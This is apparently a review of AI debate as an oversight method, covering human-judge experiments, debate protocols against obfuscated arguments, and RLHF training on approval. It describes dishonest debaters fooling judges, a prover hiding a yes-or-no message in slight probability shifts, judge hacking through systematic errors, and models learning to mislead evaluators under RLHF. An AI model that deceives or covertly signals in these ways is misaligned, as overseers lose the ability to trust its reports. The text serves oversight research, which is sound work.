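The most recent human experiments dropped the hidden text and used much stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues report five experiments with 507 people. The debates were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and very fast supercomputers.

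Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that supersonic aircraft do or don't exist. The researchers kept the numbers of right and wrong beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between two more specific statements and said how confident they were. Those in the debate groups read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Finally, they answered again.

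In one debate, the honest side argued that the United States had restricted an existing market when it banned supersonic flights in 1973, and mentioned that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The dishonest side replied that no reliable supersonic airliner had ever existed, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who has heard of Concorde can dismiss this reply, but someone who hasn't has only two confident accounts to compare, because the rules forbade participants to look anything up.

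The table shows how judges' answers changed immediately after the debate or consultancy, before any group discussion.

| What the judges did | Judges | Right before | Right after | Moved from right to wrong | Moved from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and judged alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% |
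| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

Carro and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests). The 16-point gain comes from 92 people who happened to start well below chance. Their final score isn't impressive on its own, since tossing a coin for each of 92 questions would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

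The next two groups had also read a debate about the question they were answering, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Neither gain is statistically significant by itself, but across all three groups accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is very unlikely to be luck. Debate probably helped these judges, by closer to 10 points than 16.

Consultancy didn't help. Judges changed their answers about as often when they started out right (about 44%) as when they started out wrong (about 41%). In the three debate groups, 16% of those who started out right switched to a wrong answer, and 35% of those who started out wrong corrected their answer. Yet average confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy, compared with 10 points among the 92 people who judged a debate alone.

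Even with debate, over two fifths of the final verdicts were wrong. Among judges who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, a large improvement but still worse than guessing. An error rate this high matters a great deal when a judge is deciding whether to approve a dangerous plan, but less when developers use thousands of verdicts to learn which of two systems is more often honest.

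Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second afterwards. The corrected p-value for this result is 1.0, the highest possible, and the confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%. The evidence for transfer is that these judges did about as well as the 92 who answered the debated question itself. But that comparison is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so it can't show that the two groups were equally accurate.

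The answer key is another weakness, because no specialists checked the statements. In the supersonic example, the key marks as false the statement that the United States put public money into commercial supersonic research in the 1970s and later concluded that it wasn't viable. But the government paid for much of the work on Boeing's supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the funding in 1971. A judge who knew this could have lost a point for it.

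### Panels of judges

Several people may be harder to fool than one. Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the best final score in the human experiments.

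After a debate, judges' confidence was a reasonable guide to their accuracy. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole sample. But weighting the votes by confidence changed the final result by only two groups out of 72. The members of each group never met, and most of the votes came from the people in the table above, so the result isn't independent evidence that debate works.

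Majority voting amplifies judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent judges are each right 58% of the time, the majority is right about 62% of the time, but if each is right only 42% of the time, the majority is right about 38%. A panel therefore protects against mistakes that differ from person to person, but it would be less accurate than a single judge when an argument exploits an error most people share.

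Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose by another five points. Participants who discussed it with two AI models became three points more accurate, which could easily be chance, and also became more confident. Groups did far better on the card puzzle, but anyone with the right answer to that puzzle could prove it, which participants couldn't do in the debate about mirror molecules.

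Discussion can lead AI judges away from the right answer. Carro and colleagues instructed each model judge to hold either the true or the false general belief, had it read the debate, and then let it discuss the question with other judges. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, especially when they were right. In panels of three, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time, even though the judges who were right were slightly more confident. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

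Carro and colleagues think this might challenge Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but that seems too strong. The instructions also told the judges to revise their belief if they heard good enough reasons, and the models may have followed the two halves differently depending on whether the belief was true. In a regression for the three-judge panels that accounted for confidence, the difference between correct and mistaken minorities wasn't significant (p = 0.22).

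The pattern reversed in panels that combined different models and personas. In mixed panels of seven, correct minorities gave in 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while it slightly lowered the accuracy of uniform panels. This fits Goldman's point that a second opinion is worth little if it comes from someone who makes the same mistakes. The mixed panels varied both models and personas, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

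Requiring agreement was the worst rule tested. It cut the accuracy of uniform three-judge panels from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even when most judges started with the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

### When a model is the judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker, trusted models to do most of the judging. The evidence that this works is mixed. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o judged debates as accurately as people did, at 69.8%, and reached 78.5% when the researchers gave it personas matching the human participants. But GPT-4o also played the debaters, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge.

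In Carro and colleagues' experiments, model judges that were not instructed to hold a belief usually answered correctly without a debate, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small model. Debate can therefore make a weak judge less accurate, even when an honest debater takes part throughout.

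Elasky and colleagues studied when a second system helps a weaker judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge saw each problem in full. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A critic then decided whether it agreed, and the judge ruled on the solution. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer.

Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges and had no effect in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other pairings, judges often repeated what the critic had said and checked less than they did without a critic. One judge verified 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but 16% to 31% when it also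 heard a critic.

The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. On the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with or without rebuttals at least 94% of the time. This may be because, as Christiano argued, a programming mistake is often easy to confirm once pointed out. There is less reason to expect one objection to settle a dispute about a long-term plan.

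Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a LessWrong post about the study, objected that a judge's score can rise without the judge getting better at telling the two apart. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves 90% of them at random scores about 0.40, and one who approves half at random scores 0.50. So a critic could raise the score of a judge who approves too many solutions just by making that judge more suspicious.

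In the successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Judges who had only become more suspicious would have rejected more correct solutions too, so suspicion alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

The same reader complained that the arrangement "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", because the critic was free to agree and didn't have to win. The reply accepted that the format wasn't adversarial. This makes it more like consulting a reviewer than holding a debate, and it doesn't test the situation that worries people most, in which a capable system tries to convince the judge of a false answer. Some researchers are deliberately moving away from contests. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concern that debate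 rewards models for persuading the judge, which may not always lead to the truth.

The two conditions are only a hypothesis, because they are based on five pairings. Elasky and colleagues also say that the obfuscated arguments problem doesn't directly apply to their format, because the theory assumes a different structure. But a flaw in the proposer's solution that the critic couldn't find would still be a problem in practice. The critic would be no better than the judge at recognising that the solution was wrong, and the study's results suggest that such a critic wouldn't help.

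### Beyond what an expert can mark

Researchers can score a judge only if they know the right answer. They often get the answer by "sandwiching" an AI system between a judge who knows less than the system and an expert who knows more. This works for today's systems on many subjects, but it can't test debaters far more capable than any human, because no expert could check the judge's verdicts.

Researchers can study superhuman debaters indirectly by keeping the questions within human knowledge and using a weaker judge. Joshua Engels and colleagues did this in 2025 by having models of different strengths play four games that represent oversight. At a given gap in ability, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success, but in every game that chance fell as the other side became stronger. However, in Carro and colleagues' experiments, people improved after reading debates while the smallest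 models got worse, so we can't infer from small models how people would cope with a superhuman debater.

Researchers could also use questions that nobody can answer yet but somebody soon will. For example, people could judge a debate about a mathematical conjecture shortly before a proof checker confirms or rejects a formal proof. Such experiments could use debaters who know more than any expert, but they would cover only claims that eventually become checkable. Judges might do worse on moral and strategic questions that can never be checked.

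The dishonest debaters in these experiments also had little chance to obfuscate. In the reading experiments, the honest debater could always go back to the text. Carro and colleagues gave each debater 300 words, far too few for an argument with hundreds of steps. Their debaters were ordinary chat models told to defend an assigned statement, and hadn't trained against the judges to learn what fools them. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures how judges cope with an average false argument, not the worst one a system could find.

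Longer debates without fixed rounds leave more room for persuasive but wrong arguments. Barnes's team had given up on that format by 2020 because it was unreliable. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines it again.

Researchers could test obfuscation directly without a superhuman system. They could collect long arguments for false conclusions, like the ones Barnes's team wrote, mix them with sound arguments of the same length, and count how often judges accepted each kind. The opposing debater would know which conclusions were false but not where the flaws were.

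## 2023 to 2026: debate rules meant to make obfuscation lose

While some researchers tested debate on people, others looked for rules that would make an obfuscated argument lose even though the honest debater can't find its flaw.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate. One debater writes out every step of its argument, and the opponent names one step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the step is wrong, the opponent wins. Otherwise, the first debater wins.

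*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, gives the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system has to find the studies, drop those with clear flaws in their methods and combine the rest statistically. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of human judgment, but asking people about every study would be slow and expensive, so the system writes down a prediction of what a human expert would say about each one. The opponent then points to a prediction it thinks is wrong, and a human expert judges only that study.

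Obfuscation fails under these rules because a person could check any single step, and an opponent that can predict the judge's answers can go through the whole argument and find the bad step. This takes little more work than producing an honest argument, however much effort the dishonest debater put into the false argument.

The drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. For a rule of thumb learned in training, that version might be as long as the training data. And if an argument had a million steps that only AI systems could follow, and explaining each one to a person took another million, the full version would have a trillion steps.

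A debater can cut the argument from a trillion steps to two million by writing out the first million, letting the opponent choose one, and explaining only that one. But the opponent may not know which of those steps are true when it chooses, so the obfuscated arguments problem comes back.

The post suggests letting the opponent set similar problems, built so that it secretly knows the answers. For example, if a debater claims to know that RSA-2048 has no factors in some range, the opponent could multiply two primes of its own and ask the debater to recover them. Failure would suggest that the debater has no way of knowing what it claims. The idea works for some kinds of problem but not others.

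### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the shortcut but gives the opponent an easier job. One debater, the prover, defends an answer to a yes-or-no question. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that the estimator agrees with it.
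2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the original claim would be true. The prover gains points if the estimator's earlier probability missed this result in the direction the prover named, and loses points if it missed in the other direction.
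5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it, and so on for a fixed number of levels.
6. The judge rules on the last subclaim. The prover gains or loses points according to how far the estimator's probability was from the ruling and whether the prover named the right direction.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. Each round is worth more points than the one before, so the judge's ruling counts most.

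An honest prover can catch a dishonest estimator by challenging its estimates. Suppose the estimator gives a true claim a probability of only 60%, and the prover marks this as too low. If the estimator gives the subclaims probabilities that make the claim 90% likely, it contradicts itself and loses an average of 0.3 points multiplied by the round's weight. To avoid that, it has to give at least one subclaim too low a probability. The prover picks the subclaim with the worst estimate, and the process repeats until the estimator contradicts itself or the debate reaches the judge.

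Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Under the old rules, the opponent had to guess. The estimator can instead say that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and the whole claim a probability of 0%, so there is no contradiction for the prover to exploit.

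The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's 90% is off by 0.1. If the prover divides that subclaim in the same way, the estimator gives each of the ten new ones 99% and is off by about 0.01. On average, the prover gains nothing from even these small errors. If the judge rules at this point and the prover has said "too low", the prover gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, where it has picked the false subclaim.

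A prover that secretly knew which subclaim was false could do better by picking it and saying that 90% was too high. The protocol therefore lets the estimator run copies of the prover while working out its probabilities, so the estimator can work out anything about the subclaims that the prover can.

### Stable and fragile arguments

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but the estimator says exactly one is false, without saying which. It is completely wrong about the claim, yet its probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1, or 0.01 after another round. The honest prover knows the estimates are too low and can gain these amounts, but they soon become tiny.

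How serious this is depends on the argument's stability, meaning how little its conclusion changes when its subclaims become slightly less probable. The researchers measure this with a number *ρ* (rho). If each subclaim's answer has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*.

This has to hold however the errors go together, and a lower *ρ* means a more stable argument.

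Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug support it. Suppose 60 of 90 studies do. The claim becomes false if 15 of the 60 have fatal flaws, because that leaves only 45 of the 90, which is not a majority. If somebody chooses those 15 at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being flawed, and the conclusion is certain to be wrong. So *ε* is 1/4, the chance of a wrong conclusion is 1, and *ρ* is 4.

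A conjunction, which is true only if all its *q* subclaims are true, has *ρ* = *q*. If exactly one subclaim, chosen at random, is false, each has a 1/*q* chance of being false but the conjunction is certain to be false, so *ρ* is at least *q*. It can't be higher, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is *q* × *ε*. The claim that a conference timetable meets all of its 200 requirements therefore has *ρ* = 200.

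### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of levels at which the prover divides claims.

The first part, completeness, protects an honest prover. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, its average score is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does:

E[prover's score] ≥ 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1).

The second part, soundness, protects the judge. For any prover, however dishonest, some estimator of comparable computing power can hold its average score across questions to

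E[prover's score] ≤ P(the prover's answer is correct)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* (eta) is an allowance that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. Soundness doesn't require the argument to be stable or the subclaims to be answerable. A prover that gives the right answer 90% of the time can therefore earn only about 90% of the honest reward, and training should push it towards being right more often.

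The reward for honesty can be very small. The table shows what completeness guarantees with five levels if the prover divides every claim in the same way.

| When the conclusion is true | *ρ* | Guaranteed honest reward |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three safeguards works, and all three do | 1 | 1 |
| Most studies support it, and 60 of 90 do | 4 | 1/4,096 |
| All ten subclaims are true | 10 | 1/1,000,000 |
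| Most papers support it, and 50 of 99 do | 50 | about 1/15.6 billion |

The judge's ruling at the end is worth up to a full point, so a reward of 1/4,096 is hard to detect beside it. In the drug example, developers would need to run roughly a thousand debates before they learned anything useful from the scores. That is still much less work than searching the whole argument, since five levels of 90 studies contain about 5.9 billion final subclaims.

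"Comparable computing power" may also understate how large the estimator has to be. The upper limit on its size grows with 2^(3*q*)/*η*², among other things. With ten subclaims in each round, 2^(3*q*) is about a billion. To tell a prover that is always right from one that is right 90% of the time, when the honest reward is 1/4,096, *η* has to be below 1/40,960, which makes 1/*η*² about 1.7 billion. These figures come from an upper limit in a proof, and a real model might need far less. But the proof shows only that a good estimator exists, because the procedure that constructs it uses the true answers, which nobody has.

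Developers would have to train the estimator, and the theorem assumes that the estimator adapts to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. The researchers suggest updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. They report no experiments, so their work doesn't show whether language models trained this way would stop obfuscating.

The main theorem in the first preprint, from 2025, contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors on the July 2026 version.

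The original definition considered small changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected one considers small changes in the probability of each subclaim on its own. In the example of the single hidden flaw, each of the ten subclaims is 90% likely to be true on its own, but certainly false if the other nine are true. The original definition therefore seems to exclude this case. The acknowledgements also credit the proof-checking language Lean with exposing Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

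### True arguments that lose

Prover-estimator debate protects the judge from deception by rejecting some correct arguments. A cautious estimator gives almost the same probabilities to a fragile argument with one hidden flaw as to a fragile argument with none, so the rules can't accept only the sound one, and they reject both. The number *ρ* makes precise Barnes and Christiano's warning about large arguments that depend on every step.

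This policy seems reasonable for evidence that people have to weigh. A judge should be suspicious of an argument that relies on 50 papers out of 99 when each paper's quality is a matter of opinion and a single mistake would reverse the conclusion.

It is a much worse policy for mathematics, where a proof fails if any step is wrong. The researchers hope that questions might fall into two groups, so that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of the mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. But some important claims may not fit into either group. For example, the claim that a plan has no fatal flaw depends on every part of the plan, and nobody can state it precisely enough for a proof checker.

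The prover can sometimes avoid the problem by finding a different argument. It needs only one stable way to divide the claim, and training would reward it for finding it. In the researchers' example of a large software change, the prover can't rely on the judge to trust a chain of reasoning about every line. It can instead supply many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion still holds if a few of them are worthless.

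The same could apply to plans. If a plan is safe only when all three of its safeguards work, the argument for it has *ρ* = 3. If all three work but any one would be enough, *ρ* = 1. So a judge could reasonably ask an AI system for a plan with backups, because the argument that it is safe would be easier to check. This helps when the system can redesign what it is defending, as an engineer can. It doesn't help with a theorem, because a mathematician can't redesign it to be true in three independent ways.

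Stability also doesn't show that the judge has asked the right question. If companies sponsored most of the studies of a drug, the claim that most studies support it can be stable and true even if the drug doesn't work. The rules require everyone to agree on how the subclaims support the conclusion, and a persuasive system might win at that point, before anyone debates individual studies.

### Catching a lie by random choice

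Prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only on average across many questions, so a judge can't determine from the scores of one debate whether a particular answer is correct.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, describes a protocol that works for each question and handles the same class of arguments. The prover divides its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them, using the same number *ρ*. If *ρ* is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the prover has to defend it in the same way. After *d* levels, the judge rules on the remaining subclaim.

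In the drug example, the opponent randomly picks one of the 60 studies that the prover calls favourable. If the prover is lying when it says that most studies support the drug, at least 15 of the 60 don't, so the opponent has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of those. The opponent only has to understand the argument's structure, without knowing which studies are bad or giving probabilities for them.

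With five levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of catching a lie. An honest prover with a stable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the answer after a single loss. About 3,067 runs will catch a lie 95% of the time. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, which should make training easier than if each side had to adapt to the other.

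Li and his co-authors prove that no debate protocol can do much better if debaters can learn what the judge would say only by asking. Finding a false subclaim takes on the order of *ρ*^*d* checks, even when the opponent is honest and can see the whole argument. In the drug example, being right 95% of the time takes at least 922 checks. For a conjunction that the prover divides in half ten times, *ρ* is 2 and *ρ*^*d* is 1,024, the number of steps in the argument. For the obfuscated arguments that troubled Barnes's team, the protocol therefore offers no real saving over checking every step.

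### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues found that the number of bits (0s or 1s) of a debate a judge has to read to reach the right verdict grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question. This holds even for the hardest problems that debate can settle, the class PSPACE. A limit of 922 checks may seem to conflict with this result.

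The method is a version of doubly-efficient debate. One debater writes down the result of every elementary step in a long computation, and the other gives the address of one step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the address, the result of that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation of about a million steps, the address takes 20 bits and the result and two values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits. Letting the judge choose what to read at random would barely reduce that number.

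Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only around 20 queries for a question a million bits long, however complex the problem. That is too optimistic as a general figure, because their formula also depends on how much work the judge would otherwise have to do. If checking the debate directly took a million cubed steps, the judge would still need to read only about 63 bits.

But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the opponent always knows which address to give. The October result counts both the judge's checks and the checks the opponent needs to find the flaw. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge makes one check because the opponent has already gone through the entire argument. The main obstacle is therefore that the opponent may not have enough computing power to find out what to show the judge, rather than the judge's reading time.

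### Influence through a correct verdict

A judge who reaches the right verdict may still come away with false beliefs about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the prover can show this in several ways. To make the judge also blame neglected maintenance, it can choose the evidence that points that way. Every statement may be true, and the verdict is correct. The opponent has no reason to object, because the debate isn't about who is to blame.

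Holland and colleagues show that this freedom exists even under the strict rules of doubly-efficient debate. In the version they use, the prover reports a probability at each step, and the opponent challenges any report that is too far off. To send a hidden yes-or-no message, the prover makes every report slightly too high for yes or slightly too low for no. If each shift is small enough, the prover's chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point, but someone who reads the whole debate can gradually recover the message.

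The formal result is weaker than the example. The theorem covers changes of less than about 0.04 percentage points, and the information conveyed grows with the number of steps multiplied by the square of the change. At that rate, the debate would need nearly six million steps before the theorem implied that a substantial part of a single yes-or-no message had been conveyed. Holland and colleagues also measure what a reader could learn from the debate rather than what a person would come to believe. A debater using ordinary language has far more freedom, since it can choose which facts to mention and in what order.

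One proposed rule lets the opponent object to a steady drift across many reports, even when no single report is far enough off to challenge. Under this rule, an honest prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and a prover whose reports drift far enough wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to audit more of the debate, however. By the proposal's formula, the check must cover more than 256 reports before it catches any of the small changes that previously made almost no difference to the outcome.

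The bridge debate has no equally simple check, because nobody has a list of unbiased evidence to compare with what the prover chose. The judge could hold a separate debate about the cause of the damage, but only after noticing that the first debate had suggested an answer.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The debate theorems treat the judge as an oracle, which in computer science means a source that answers any question in one step, and they count its answers as the truth. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the aim is to give AI systems the same incentives they would have if people could judge every step. So if people would approve a false conclusion even after checking every step, a perfect debate would also lead them to approve it.

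People also make random mistakes, and some of these protocols can tolerate only a few. Suppose a judge in the October protocol gets one ruling in 1,000 wrong. Over 3,067 runs, an honest prover would then lose at least once about 95% of the time, so a single loss would be almost no evidence that the prover had lied. The judge could instead count losses, expecting about three for an honest prover and six for a dishonest one, and hold more debates until the difference was clear. This works if the mistakes are random and the judge knows how common they are.

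Doubly-efficient debate has a version for judges whose answers vary. The judge answers the disputed question many times, and the average settles the dispute. Holland and colleagues use a form that needs at least about 20 million answers. In the theory, this number is a constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The proof probably uses larger numbers than necessary, but no person will answer a question even a thousand times independently.

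Repetition doesn't help with systematic mistakes, and a capable debater can look for them. Suppose a sound argument has a million steps and the judge would wrongly reject one in 10,000. A dishonest opponent could win by naming any of those 100 steps. Similarly, a dishonest prover can place its one false step where the judge would wrongly accept it. Both strategies are forms of judge hacking, and experiments that train AI systems on human approval suggest that such systems do learn judges' errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lists systematic human error among the problems its protocol doesn't solve.

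The judge's mistakes may do even more damage during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies debaters that have to learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. In ordinary learning theory, a system that gets occasional wrong feedback can bring its error rate down to roughly the rate of wrong feedback. With debate, this is impossible for some problems. If the best learner would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, then *k* misjudged debates can force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*.

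In one of the paper's examples, every question has the same answer, either yes or no, and the debaters have to find out which. Even a judge who follows the rules perfectly gives the wrong verdict after one in four of the possible debates. The debaters can learn to allow for this, and on average they make fewer than nine mistakes however many questions they face. If the judge also gives a wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, right and wrong verdicts become equally common, so the debaters learn nothing and get half their answers wrong.

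The same paper finds that competition can make learning harder. In another constructed example, competing debaters may get half of the questions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But neither debater in this model wants the judge to believe something false. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had rejected rewarding debaters jointly because two dishonest debaters could agree on a lie.

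Zhang and colleagues' scoring method includes a number for how reliably the person carries out each check. Debate theory could include a similar number, but it would have to measure the judge's reliability against a debater that is looking for mistakes, and it would have to be very high. In the drug example, errors can quadruple at each level, so after five levels even a 0.1% error rate on the smallest subclaims is too high to guarantee anything about the conclusion. With one level, a 2% error rate would limit the chance of a wrong conclusion to 8%.

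*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* suggests that theorists could get past its limit on fragile arguments by no longer treating the judge as a black box. Elsewhere in computer science, checkers become much more powerful when the protocol can use the details of how they work. The researchers doubt this is possible with people, since it would require something close to reading the code of human judgment. If it were possible, a dishonest debater could use the same code to find where the judge goes wrong.

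## 2024 to 2026: training on approval and the exploitation of judges

The debate theorems take the judge's answers as the truth, and most of the experiments used debaters who hadn't trained against their judges. But developers train AI systems on judges' approval, and this can make a system persuasive and wrong even if it doesn't aim to deceive anyone.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. If the score is a judge's approval, that approval is the only information training gives the model about which answers are true.

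Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge approves 90% of them. The judge also approves 10% of the incorrect answers, always because of the same feature, such as a reassuring tone. In each round of training, answers that the judge always approves, including the incorrect ones with this feature, double in frequency relative to answers it never approves. Correct answers, which it approves 90% of the time, become 1.9 times as frequent on the same measure.

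| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Wrong answers the judge approves | Wrong answers the judge rejects | Judge's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 7 | 87% | 12% | 1% | 90% |
| 50 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 96% |
| 100 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 99% |

At first the model becomes more accurate, because training mostly removes answers that the judge was right to reject. After seven rounds accuracy starts to fall, because the judge approves the reassuring wrong answers slightly more often than the correct ones. The judge applies the same standards throughout. A developer who saw only the approval rate would have no reason to stop at round seven.

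Simply choosing among answers can have a similar effect. If a judge approves one bad answer in ten, it will approve at least one of 20 independent bad answers 88% of the time. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems and kept the one that did best with a model judge. With more solutions to choose from, the judge approved more often but accuracy fell.

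### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people can't rate every answer a model gives in training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at misleading people when nobody has asked them to.

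In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of such arguments and the other on general human preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

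The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
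| Reading, trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers had become more convincing. In the first row, the evaluators were less accurate after training than random guessing would be.

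After training, the model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the tests that the students wrote, even though the model had never seen them. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the model on whether its answers were actually correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

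Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't have recognised the right answer. The model in training saw only its beginning, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

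Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that a reward model without the passage represents people who don't have time to check the passage. Chandna and colleagues also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short in training, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result. They didn't repeat the human evaluations.

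The critique is right that the reading experiment reveals little about ordinary training, in which a model can often earn approval by being correct. But the experiment is useful evidence about judges who can't check an answer, because training rewarded persuasive answers when it couldn't reward correct ones. Unlike the model in this experiment, a superhuman system might know the right answer, but training wouldn't favour it if the judge couldn't tell it from a wrong one.

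### Answers a weaker checker can verify

One response is to train systems to give answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems and a much weaker one to check the solutions. The strong model earned rewards for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The checker learned from both kinds of solution.

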